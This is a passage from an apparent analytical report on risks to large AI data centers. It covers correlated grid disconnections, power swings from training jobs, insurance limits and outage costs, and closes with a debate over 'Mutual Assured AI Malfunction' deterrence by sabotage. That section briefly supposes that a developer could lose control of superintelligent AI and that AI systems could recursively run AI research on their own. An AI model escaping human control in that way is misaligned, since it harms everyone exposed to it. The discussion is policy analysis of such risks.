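The same dips reached all the sites at the same instant, and many sites had similar equipment. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the industry copied its reference designs from campus to campus, so that "correlated design produced correlated tripping". He adds that no individual setting was wrong. Switching to batteries has almost no downside for an owner, and failing to switch can be ruinous, so every owner has a reason to set the threshold cautiously, even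 though the grid suffers the consequences.

### The larger repeat in July 2026

The same area lost about 1,500 MW of load again on 17 February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service at 7:56 am, and 2,970 MW of data centers moved to backup power, according to PJM. The drop in load raised the voltage, and a further 1,099 MW of data centers then disconnected because it was too high.

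Demand across PJM's territory fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, about 3.8%. This drop was somewhat smaller than the two waves combined, perhaps because some sites from the first wave had already returned. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes (NERC allows 30), and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

The second wave is the worrying part because data centers that had stayed connected through the fault then disconnected in response to what other data centers had done. The size of a loss therefore depends on the size of the loss just before it. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the fault was routine and the data centers "should not disconnect from the grid".

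### One gigawatt site in place of many

Twenty 50 MW sites are less likely than a single 1,000 MW site to disconnect from the grid all at once, but only to the extent that they react independently. The events in Virginia show that separate sites are far from independent, so spreading the load across them may make little difference during a voltage dip.

Faults within a site matter more when load is concentrated on one campus. If a gigawatt of load were split evenly among twenty sites, an operator's mistake or a bad software update in the power controls at one site would remove 50 MW. On a single campus whose buildings share controls, the same error could remove the whole gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, without any fault on the grid.

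During training, losing part of a campus's load can also cause the loss of most of it. If one of eight halls drops out of a synchronous run, the chips in the other seven have to wait, and their power draw falls toward idle within seconds.

A single large site has some advantages for grid operators. They can examine one set of settings before the site connects, write conditions into one contract and call one control room when something goes wrong. After the 2024 event, NERC had to ask data center owners what had happened. A single owner can also bring its load back in stages. Generators need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to NVIDIA, and the sudden return of a gigawatt would be harder to handle than its loss.

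Losing a gigawatt of load at Abilene, Texas, would change the grid frequency more than losing a gigawatt in Virginia, because the Texas grid is separate from the Eastern Interconnection and much smaller.

### Chips that draw power in step

An AI factory can disturb the grid even when nothing has failed. In each training step, thousands of chips compute together at nearly full power, then drop close to idle power while they wait for each other's results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports measurements from a large training job. Its power rose and fell at intervals from about a second to tens of seconds, and most of the variation lay between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second.

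*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) works out the size of the swing for Nvidia's H100 chip, which draws 700 watts at full power and about 100 when idle. Power supplies waste about a tenth of what they take in, so:

swing per chip = (700 − 100) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 667 watts

swing for 100,000 chips ≈ 67 MW

Repeated swings can do more harm than their size suggests, because a grid has natural frequencies, like a child's swing that goes higher when someone pushes at the right moment. What counts is the part of the power that rises and falls smoothly at the rhythm of the training steps. If the chips compute for 80% of each step, the size of that part is:

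(2 × 67 MW ÷ π) × sin(0.8π) ≈ 25 MW

Choukse and colleagues compare training loads with an incident in January 2019, when the output of a faulty power station in Florida swung by about 200 MW. This set off oscillations that stopped only when the unit shut down, but caused no serious disruption. By the figures above, a single unsmoothed job would need 400,000 to 800,000 H100s to match that swing, depending on whether the 200 MW was the whole swing or half of it. Abilene has about 400,000 chips that each draw more power than an H100, so one job using the whole campus could come close.

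According to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), monitoring reports have already linked AI data centers to grid oscillations near one cycle a second.

The danger to power stations is less clear. Choukse and colleagues warn that training could twist turbine shafts until they crack, but they also report that the shafts resonate at seven cycles a second or more, well above the frequencies of most of the power variation they measured. Sharp jumps in power do contain higher frequencies, but these are weaker. There is a stronger case that training could cause oscillations between distant parts of the grid, which occur below one cycle a second.

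### Software, chip settings and batteries

The simplest remedy is to give idle chips filler work. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly, which runs unneeded matrix multiplications whenever a chip's activity drops and stops when the real work resumes. It can keep a chip's power at its maximum and slows training by less than 5%. But a fault in the filler work can crash the training job, and a cloud company can't install the program without its customer's cooperation.

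Nvidia built a similar function into the GB200 module. The operator sets how fast the power may rise and fall, and a floor below which it may not drop while a job is running. In a simulation based on the measured training job, a floor of 90% of full power raised energy use by 10.5%. The floor can't go higher than 90%, and brief peaks reach 110%, so the chips' power can still vary by at least a fifth of full power. This function alone would not be enough if a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW.

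Batteries or similar storage in each rack waste little energy because they charge while the chips wait and discharge while the chips compute. They could also lower the site's peak demand. But storage big enough to cover the start and end of a whole job would be expensive, bulky and rarely needed. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend rack storage for the power swings within a job and chip settings or software for the rest.

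Wasting energy is cheaper than losing speed. For a 100 MW job, using 10.5% more energy adds about 92,000 MWh a year, or $4.6 million at an illustrative $50 per MWh. Servers and networks for 100 MW cost about $2.6 billion by Epoch AI's figures, so if they last five years, a 5% slowdown costs $26 million a year.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a smoothing program that is always on and can draw up to 800 watts. Its engineers rejected a version that would respond to events in the training job because it would have required rewriting too much of the underlying software.

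Different training methods could reduce the problem at its source. Groups of chips that don't wait for one another, as in Google's decoupled method, would drift out of step, so their power swings would partly cancel.

### Alerts, then rules

NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, a month after the Virginia event. In September 2025 it sent the companies that run the grid a Level 2 alert, which makes recommendations, and their responses showed that most had no adequate procedures for data centers. Planning studies had failed to predict the losses, according to NERC (2026).

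On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its latest and only the third in its history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions for grid companies, including collecting each data center's protection settings, studying what happens if several sites disconnect at the same time, testing new sites with the computers running, and installing recorders to capture the next disturbance. The companies had to report back by 3 August, but NERC can't penalize them for ignoring the actions, and the alert doesn't bind data centers.

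On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, ordered NERC to file binding standards for data centers and similar loads by the end of the year, according to Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG*. The Virginia loss of 22 July came six days later. In October, NERC's members approved a first set of these standards, covering sites of 50 MW or more on lines of at least 100 kV, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

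The most important requirement is the ability to ride through a fault, which means staying connected during a brief dip.

| Measure | Requires sites to ride through faults? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's Level 3 alert | No, asks grid companies to encourage it | Issued, not binding |
| NERC's first standards | No, expected in 2027 | Awaiting FERC |
| PJM's proposal | Yes | Awaiting FERC |
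| Texas grid rule | Yes | In force since 1 August 2026 |

PJM's rule may do little about the data centers that disconnected in July 2026. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) applied to existing sites when their owners modified them enough, which suggests that it would exempt unmodified ones. If the final version does the same, most of those data centers could keep their settings. Savalia concedes that some existing sites cannot ride through a fault, and that adding this capability can require a design change that takes years.

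Texas addressed power shortages before it addressed the surplus caused by a sudden loss of load. Its Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new loads of 75 MW or more and provides for cutting their supply or moving them to backup generation in an emergency. The ride-through rule followed in 2026. For sites whose settings are in doubt, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, tells planners to assume that they disconnect when the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds and do not reconnect. Every dip in the 2024 event was deeper and longer than that, so a planner using this assumption would have predicted a total loss of load at the first dip. Most of the real sites stayed connected until the third. This harsh assumption gives owners a reason to disclose their real settings.

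On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered an audit of every data center waiting for a grid connection before any more projects could proceed, according to *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026).

Data centers can help the grid by switching to backup power when operators ask them to. During a shortage in October 2026, a federal order let PJM call on backup generation as a last resort, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. The equipment that took 3,800 MW of demand off the grid without warning in July could have provided the same relief on request.

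### What a gas plant on the site changes

An AI factory that runs entirely on its own gas plant is not affected by a fault on a distant transmission line, and its shutdown can't suddenly leave the grid with a gigawatt of surplus power.

A data center that runs off the grid must balance supply and demand by itself. The generation for Colossus 2 is about 1,300 MW. If a plant of that size has the same four seconds of stored energy as in the earlier example and one 150 MW building disconnects, the frequency starts to rise by 0.87 Hz per second. That is nearly 40 times as fast as in the 2024 example, although the lost load is a tenth of the size. Swings in demand from training also disturb such a small system more, which is probably one reason SpaceXAI installed batteries at Colossus 2.

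The site also depends on its gas supply. Diesel for backup generators can be stored on site, but gas for a plant of this size arrives continuously by pipeline. A pipeline failure could stop every turbine at once. Cold weather adds to the risk because homes need more gas on the days when wells and pipes are most likely to freeze.

The site can fall back on the grid if its own plant fails, but only if the grid has the capacity ready. When a gigawatt plant fails and the site switches over, grid operators face a sudden gigawatt of new demand, the reverse of the sudden loss of load in Virginia. Data Center Frontier's *PJM Moves to Redefine Behind-the-Meter Power for AI Data Centers* points out that planners' models may not include the site until that day. In February 2026 PJM proposed that new sites above 50 MW no longer be allowed to subtract their own generation from the demand PJM plans for.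 Under a rule like that, an owner could pay to reserve grid capacity that it rarely uses, or save the money and accept that a failed pipeline will shut the site down.

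## Insuring a data center worth tens of billions of dollars

In 2026, insurers would cover only part of the value of the largest AI sites against accidents such as fires and tornadoes. Owners, tenants and lenders carried the rest of the risk, and ordinary policies excluded war and many kinds of outage. Because insurers specialize in pricing large accidents, the amount of cover they will sell for a single address is a useful outside measure of how much concentration adds to risk.

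### How insurers measure a site

Total insured value is the cost of replacing all insurable property at a site, sometimes plus the income the site would lose while closed. At some AI campuses, the replacement value, including chips, can reach $50 billion, according to Swiss Re Institute's *Time to build* (2026). Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Insurance Capacity Strained as Average Project Values Surge* (2026) reports that the insurer Zurich North America found that the average insured value of a data center project had risen from about $150 million to $3 billion in five years.

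Insurers rarely expect to lose a whole campus at once, so they size a policy by a smaller number, the probable maximum loss. ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured*, in the construction trade press, describes this as an engineering estimate of the largest likely loss from events such as fire or severe weather. The maximum foreseeable loss is a more pessimistic estimate that usually assumes alarms and sprinklers fail and only solid walls or open space stop the fire, though definitions differ among insurers.

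Each of Abilene's eight buildings cost about $3.9 billion with its chips. If the gaps between them would stop a fire, even the harsher estimate of the loss from fire is one building, an eighth of the $31.2 billion campus. A tornado can cross those gaps. *Insuring AI* (2026), by the reinsurer Swiss Re (a company that insures insurers), warns that one storm can damage several buildings, so the loss can exceed an estimate that assumes only one is hit. Swiss Re calculates that about 40% of US data center capacity could be in areas with three or more days of significant tornadoes a year, though a tornado in such an area is still very unlikely to hit a particular campus.

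Business interruption cover pays for income the owner loses while repairing damaged property. Delay-in-startup cover does the same for a site that has not yet opened.

Many insurers share the risk of each large site. In a quota share, each insurer takes a fixed percentage of every loss. In a layered program, one group might pay the first $500 million of a loss and another group the next billion. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers about $250 million of coverage for a single data center construction project. Insuring one site for $10 billion therefore takes 40 or more insurers, according to Snape in *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers*.

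### How much cover one site can get

The largest limits on offer rose quickly during 2026. The table compares them with Epoch AI's estimate of Abilene's cost.

| Source of cover | Stage of the project | Limit ($ billion) | Share of $31.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical large policy arranged by Marsh | Construction | 1.5 to 3.5 | 5 to 11% |
| Marsh's Nimbus program | Construction | 2.7 | 9% |
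| Program assembled by Willis | Construction | about 3 | 10% |
| Aon's program, since July | Construction and operation | 5 | 16% |
| Marsh's Stratus exchange, since August | Operation | 10 | 32% |

Marsh, Willis and Aon are brokers, so they arrange cover but insurers carry the risk. Their limits can't simply be added together, because the same insurers may take part in several programs. The $10 billion is also a maximum, and nobody has committed to providing the full amount. Stratus gives owners access to 30 providers of capital, and each decides separately whether to take part in a given placement, according to Marsh (2026).

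Sedat Kunt of Marsh told ENR that he knew of only three data center policies above $5 billion. He said he could place $8 billion or $9 billion for an owner willing to go without delay-in-startup cover. That cover is expensive because the lost rent on a giant campus can nearly equal the cost of building it.

Patricia Kwan, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, estimates that insurers cover "only a third, maybe at best half" of a large campus. Kunt's share seems lower, since he starts with a limit of $2.5 billion for a $10 billion project. Both could be right if Kwan counts several policies on the same campus. Most construction policies cover only the building, and the owner of the chips insures them separately.

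The next table shows how much of a loss would go unpaid at two policy limits if one policy covered all the property at Abilene. The table also includes one of the two larger buildings that Crusoe is putting up for Microsoft next door.

| Property destroyed | Value ($ billion) | Unpaid with a $3.5 billion limit | Unpaid with a $10 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Stargate building | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
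| Three Stargate buildings | 11.7 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| One Microsoft building | 12.7 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| All eight Stargate buildings | 31.2 | 27.7 | 21.2 |

The loss from a fire in a single Stargate building would be close to the most the insurance market can cover. The same fire in one of the Microsoft buildings would cost more than losing three Stargate buildings, so dividing a site into separate halls gives less financial protection as the contents of each hall become more valuable.

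Insurers also have little claims experience to draw on. Allianz Commercial's *Data center boom ushers in a new era of infrastructure risks* (2026) analyzed data center claims totaling about $800 million, less than 3% of Abilene's value. Swiss Re estimates that natural catastrophes could cause a loss of nearly $10 billion at a single site, almost as much as the roughly $10.6 billion that insurers worldwide collect in data center premiums each year.

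Swiss Re Institute nevertheless considers these sites "fundamentally insurable" by private companies. Its parent sells reinsurance and hopes to grow in this market, but the claim is plausible if it means cover up to the probable maximum loss. For full replacement value, its *Insuring AI* report says the industry can support only a fraction of the limits that lenders want at competitive rates.

### Who bears the rest

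Whoever owns the damaged property bears the uninsured loss first. In the most common type of data center lease, the landlord insures the building and the tenant insures its own equipment, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Bricks And Mortar*. Under some leases, the tenant insures everything. If Abilene's lease follows the common pattern, the Crusoe joint venture would insure about $9.9 billion of land, buildings and utility works, and Oracle would insure about $21.3 billion of servers and networks. OpenAI owns neither, so property insurance would not compensate it for losing the computing capacity.

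Large technology companies often insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. A captive lets the company set money aside and buy reinsurance, but any risk it doesn't reinsure stays within the group. Oil companies used the same approach for deepwater projects when commercial cover ran out.

Self-insurance is reasonable for a company like Amazon or Google, which has many sites and could pay for the loss of one. It is much riskier for a joint venture with a single campus. Mondaq adds that it also puts landlords at risk, because no outside party assesses the risk or pays the claim when a tenant insures itself.

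Lenders have responded by asking for guarantees. Carrier Management (2026) reports that extra guarantees cover insurance shortfalls at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. Swiss Re Institute lists Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that have backed data center financing with guarantees. A guarantee moves the lender's risk to a stronger company, so much of the risk of these separately financed sites returns to a few large technology companies.

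### Outages that insurance does not cover

Business interruption policies usually require physical damage, so a power cut that leaves the equipment intact often isn't covered. Waiting periods also leave the owner to bear the first part of any loss. Hamish Ravindran of the broker Howden called outages "a huge uninsured gap", according to The Business Times' *US$7 trillion data-centre boom is creating gaps in insurance cover in Apac*. In 18 months of searching, he found three insurers that came close to a solution.

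This gap includes some of the most likely causes of an outage at a large site. If the cold at Abilene burst pipes, a claim might succeed, but it would probably fail if the cooling equipment only shut down, even though the chips were idle for just as long.

A claim can be hard to value even when there is damage. Policies that pay for lost sales were developed for factories whose income depended on one location, according to Bracewell's *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims Difficulty* (2026). Suppose a company loses a data center and moves its users to another by pausing a training run there. The policy would pay little because sales would hardly fall, even though the company's next model would be late.

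One alternative is parametric cover, which pays an agreed sum when a measured event occurs, such as a certain number of hours without power. The owner doesn't have to prove damage, but the payment may be much larger or smaller than the actual loss.

### What a day offline costs

If Abilene's owners write off its cost evenly over five years, the value wasted while it stands idle is:

whole campus = $31.2 billion ÷ (5 × 365 days) ≈ $17 million a day

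one building = $3.9 billion ÷ (5 × 365 days) ≈ $2 million a day

The sum is too high because it treats everything on the site as if it wore out in five years. The buildings, electrical systems and cooling can last up to 40 years, according to Swiss Re Institute. Spreading their $9.9 billion over 40 years and the remaining $21.3 billion over five lowers the figure to about $12 million a day.

Interest on the full $31.2 billion, at an illustrative 8% a year, adds almost $7 million a day, and it continues while the site is closed. An idle site saves about $1 million a day on electricity at $50 per MWh. With all three changes, the total is about $18 million, so the simple sum is a fair estimate of the daily cost of owning the campus.

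The $17 million doesn't include lost revenue, which would raise the figure if the site normally makes a profit. Lost revenue should replace most of the $17 million instead of being added to it, because customers' payments normally cover the cost of the chips. If the campus earned $30 million a day, a day offline would cost its owners about $29 million after the saving on electricity.

The sum also leaves out the cost of delayed models. A developer that releases a model three days late may lose almost nothing, or may lose customers to a competitor that released first. This loss raises the total and falls mainly on OpenAI, but no one can estimate it reliably.

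The five-year assumption also affects how the loss is spread over time. If the chips lose a third of their value in the first year, a day offline that year wastes over $19 million on chips alone, and a day offline in the fifth year wastes much less.

When all eight buildings work on the same training run, the failure of one costs at least $2 million a day in wasted capacity, and may cost up to $17 million a day until engineers restart the run without it.

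Short outages still cost much less than the destruction of a building. Leaving two buildings idle for three days, roughly what the cold may have caused at Abilene, would waste about $13 million. Destroying one building would cost as much as leaving the whole campus idle for seven and a half months.

### The Daejeon fire

In September 2025, a battery backup unit exploded during maintenance at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon. The resulting fire stopped 647 government services, including emergency response and tax systems, according to Swiss Re.

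The fire also destroyed G-Drive, a system that stored civil servants' working files. Korean officials said at the time that it held about 858 terabytes and had no backup elsewhere. More than a month after the fire, some government services were still offline.

The government lost those files because it had not taken the fairly ordinary precaution of copying them to another site. Doing so would have been easy by the standards of an AI company. A 100 Gbit/s connection can send 858 terabytes to another city in about 19 hours, and later copies would need to include only the changes.

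In a 15-year study by the insurer FM, fires caused 10.9% of data center loss events but 42.3% of the cost. Swiss Re reports that new designs move lithium-ion batteries into the server racks, which adds a source of ignition that these rooms did not have before. In 2026 FM raised the fire resistance it recommends for walls from one hour to two. This would help confine a fire to one hall, which matters more when the hall holds billions of dollars of chips.

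### What a developer can copy and what it must rebuild

An AI developer's equivalent of G-Drive is its model files, code, training data and records of experiments. The model files take only minutes to send abroad. Training data can be much larger, but a developer can copy it abroad once and leave it there. Someone could steal a model from any place that holds a copy, so the developer has to guard each one.

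The equipment is much harder to replace. At the pace of Oracle's summer deliveries to Abilene, replacing the 50,000 chips in one building would take about five weeks, but Oracle had placed its orders long in advance.

Electrical equipment can take longer to replace than chips. In the United States, delivery times for high-voltage transformers and gas turbines can reach several years, according to Swiss Re Institute. Delivery times for cooling equipment vary more because some of it is custom-made, and the institute warns that damage to custom-made equipment can cause substantial delays. Constructing a new building takes well over a year.

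A damaged site can't reopen until the necessary part that takes longest to replace is in place. An owner with several sites could store one spare transformer away from all of them, for whichever site needs it. This is one of the few protections that cost less per site as a company spreads across more sites.

Some owners already cope with shortages by reusing old parts, which can make a later breakdown more likely. Owners can also move equipment from an unfinished campus, which shortens the outage but delays the new site, so part of the loss occurs there instead.

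### War and terrorism

Ordinary property policies exclude war, including undeclared war, because it can damage many insured buildings in one country within days, and premiums from undamaged buildings may not cover the claims. Tornadoes pose the same concentration problem for insurers on a smaller scale. The war exclusion would explain the unconfirmed report that Amazon's loss in the Gulf was uninsured.

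Owners can buy separate cover for terrorism and, in some places, for political violence, but in much smaller amounts than for fire. Aon (2026) offers up to $5 billion for construction, property damage and business interruption, and up to $1 billion for terrorism. That $1 billion would pay for about a quarter of one Stargate building at Abilene.

Governments have stepped in before when private insurers could not cover a risk. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act limits the liability of nuclear plant operators, and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires the federal government to share large terrorism losses. Swiss Re Institute lists both as past responses to hard-to-insure risks, but for AI infrastructure it lists only private remedies, such as better engineering and new sources of capital.

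Because of the exclusions, a payout can also depend on who the attacker was. An insurer that relies on an exclusion generally has to show that it applies. That is fairly simple when a government claims responsibility for a drone strike, as Iran did. It is harder when a fire starts in an electrical room and investigators suspect a foreign state but can't prove it. The owner might then wait years for payment on a valid claim worth billions of dollars, even though the site needs rebuilding at once.

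## Two proposals: deterrence by threatened sabotage, and stronger protection of sites

Insurers leave the risk of war to owners and governments, and researchers have proposed two opposite ways for governments to deal with it. One group wants the biggest AI projects to stay exposed to sabotage, so that no country dares to race for dominance. The other wants to make those projects so hard to stop that attacking them is pointless. They disagree about whether it is good that so much AI computing sits on large, visible sites.

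### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly every task. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power would let a rival build such AI alone. The rival might use it to invent weapons that nobody else could match, or might lose control of it, and either outcome would threaten everyone else. Other states would therefore have a reason to disable the project before it was finished. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

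The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Unlike MAD, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens sabotage before a project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They add that MAIM needs to work only for some years, until states can reach a verifiable agreement.

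The threat comes in steps, from covert interference and cyberattacks up to physical attacks on data centers and, at the extreme, wider hostilities. Starting low gives the other side a chance to back down. Threats against data centers had been proposed before. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, as David Abecassis recounts in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025).

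Large data centers make the threat of sabotage credible. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so big and hot that owners can't easily put them underground. The MAIM proposal therefore recommends siting data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and warns against hardening a project in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation.

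The argument has four premises:

1. Rivals can see the project.
2. They can stop it in time.
3. They would rather strike than lose the race.
4. The country they threaten understands what would provoke them.

### Seeing the project

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, makes the most detailed case against the premise that rivals can see the project. It appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits. Arnold objects that MAIM relies on watching chips, computing capacity and data centers, when better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending far less than American developers, and senior US officials said they were surprised.

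Arnold describes two ways the United States could misjudge when to use sabotage. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and start sabotaging it. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and act too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of war but reply that this would be true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also expect the threat of sabotage to help, because it gives states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis had already called this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to act at a certain point unless it can tell when a rival has reached that point, which requires the inspections that the threat is supposed to win. MAIM's defenders can best answer that states can start with ordinary spying and add inspections later. This is plausible, but it would make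 the early years the most dangerous.

Satellite monitoring so far supports the premise that states can detect rivals' data centers, but not that they can identify the projects inside. Epoch AI has found most of the largest sites from public evidence alone, and an intelligence agency with better satellites and informants should find more. But an image of cooling fans shows roughly how many chips a building holds, not whether they are training a dangerous model or answering users' questions. Anthropic has used some of the same Amazon chips for training and for answering users, depending on the time of day.

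### Stopping it in time

MAIM's proponents worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and each generation builds the next. Abecassis thinks a full recursion could take only days or weeks, too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Nobody has observed a recursion, so this disagreement rests on forecasts.

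Even if a rival noticed in time, its sabotage might only slow the project. MIRI's essay argues that a developer whose training run is sabotaged can resume from the last good copy. It cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, which probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis has watched tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotage each other's AI projects. Both sides carried on at a slower pace, and neither sabotage nor missile strikes stopped AI development in any exercise he had seen. He admits that the sample is small, and the results of such games depend heavily on who designs them.

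The likely delay from losing computing capacity can be roughly calculated. Suppose that a developer's capacity doubles every seven months, as the record for a single site has, and that its progress depends on its capacity. If it loses a share *s* of its chips and then continues to grow at the same rate:

delay = 7 months × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))

OpenAI had about 14% of its capacity at Abilene at the end of 2025, and losing that site would have delayed it by about a month and a half. Anthropic had about 40% of its capacity at New Carlisle, and losing that site would have delayed it by about five months. A six-month delay would require a loss of 45%. To delay a whole country by that much, an attacker would have to disable nearly half of its AI computing capacity, and the five largest sites, all American, have only around 13% of the world's. The formula leaves out the months a developer might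 spend in disarray, so it understates the damage to a single company.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was the first response to MAIM from RAND, an American research institute. Looking back on that commentary in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hundreds is a reasonable estimate, since Epoch AI's 99 sites account for less than half of the world's capacity.

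Dispersal would further weaken the threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers could hide data centers, train models across several sites, move a training run to another building after an attack and rebuild what they lost. Some of this is closer to being practical than when they wrote, as Microsoft's Fairwater sites and Google's tests show, though no developer is known to have trained a frontier model across sites that far apart.

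On the other side, Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later essay, that computing is still very centralized, and that moving it underground or spreading it out takes money and time, during which a rival may catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same point to answer the whole objection. They argue that MAIM doesn't have to stop a determined racer, because a country that spends heavily on protecting its AI program has less to spend on research. The reply is fair, but it means MAIM only raises the cost of racing, and Abecassis doubts that a higher cost would deter a government that believes its survival is at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over racing, also predicts that deterrence would slow AI development but not halt it permanently.

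### Striking rather than losing

A state would attack a rival's data centers only if it was convinced it was about to lose everything and was willing to risk a war. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either condition would hold. When they wrote, China was about six months behind the United States, and a country that close, or one that can steal its rival's models, may never feel that desperate. Attacking would also be very risky, because the American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Even a digital attack on an American AI project might therefore start a nuclear war, and China's leaders might prefer to live with the risk of American superintelligence.

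Mazarr goes further and argues that there will be no moment of decision. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years between a discovery and a usable weapon. He writes that, according to most reports, Chinese officials also see the competition as gradual. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, other RAND researchers examined six ways AI might lead to war and judged war unlikely, according to RAND.

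Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the gap in months is the wrong measure, because a lead of a few months could become a huge lead in capability if one side automated its AI research first. Several AI companies say they are aiming for this, and a government can't base its security on the hope that they will fail. The 2025 RAND commentary had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country bidding for total dominance is the coercive one, and that those who threaten to stop it are defending themselves.

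The case for MAIM depends mostly on how sudden the change will be. If Mazarr is right about its pace, no government will ever have a good enough reason to attack, and MAIM addresses a problem that won't arise. If Hendrycks is right, governments will be tempted to strike whether or not anyone endorses MAIM.

Wildeford and Delaney had written that launching missiles at data centers was beyond the pale, and Hendrycks and Khoja had replied that norms change. In 2026 they changed quickly. Iran hit Amazon's buildings in the Gulf in March. In September a Russian attack destroyed a data center in Kyiv that belonged to the hosting company MiroHost. In October Ukrainian drones struck three data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex, according to a *Scientific American* article by Chris Stokel-Walker, translated by the news agency Interfax-Ukraine. One of the three housed two AI supercomputers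 and had to suspend operations, according to Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, which cites Reuters. All these attacks took place in wars that had already begun. They make it easier to imagine an attack on AI infrastructure during, say, a war over Taiwan, but they are weak evidence that a nuclear power would start a war to stop a training run.

For the lowest steps of the ladder, however, Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that governments routinely prepare this kind of sabotage looks correct. Police1 also cites an advisory in which American security agencies concluded that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were positioning themselves inside the networks of US critical infrastructure so they could disrupt it in a crisis.

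### Understanding the threat

MAD had an unmistakable red line, the launch of a nuclear weapon. Wildeford and Delaney see no equivalent in AI. A developer could approach superintelligence by "salami slicing", in steps so small that none seems worth a war. Abecassis adds that developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and that a model can improve a great deal after its initial training. A foreign government would have to judge a developer's progress and its models' capabilities from outside.

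Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line, the start of fully automated AI research by a large fleet of AI systems, but argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no country has yet taken down the American power grid. Limited sabotage would itself signal to a rival that it had gone too far.

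The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks because an attack on a grid is recognizable as an attack, even if the threshold for a response is unclear. AI companies train better models all the time, and even inside a company the line between using AI in research and handing research over to it is blurry. A rival might cross the threshold without noticing, or mistake a warning for a bluff. The 2025 RAND commentary, in a passage that Mazarr quotes, warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

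It also matters whether governments have heard of the idea. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that MAIM will become the default as nations "wake up to this possibility", and argues that the United States must make its own threat clear. Mazarr's later essay finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to be thinking this way so far.

Delaney is the only one of these writers to put numbers on the argument. He divides it differently, into three claims:

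| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% |

Multiplied together, they give the chance that MAIM describes what will happen:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are one person's guesses. Lowering each by ten percentage points reduces the result to 15%, and raising each by ten increases it to 39%. Even so, a one-in-four chance of something this dangerous would be a large risk.

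### Why concentration cuts both ways

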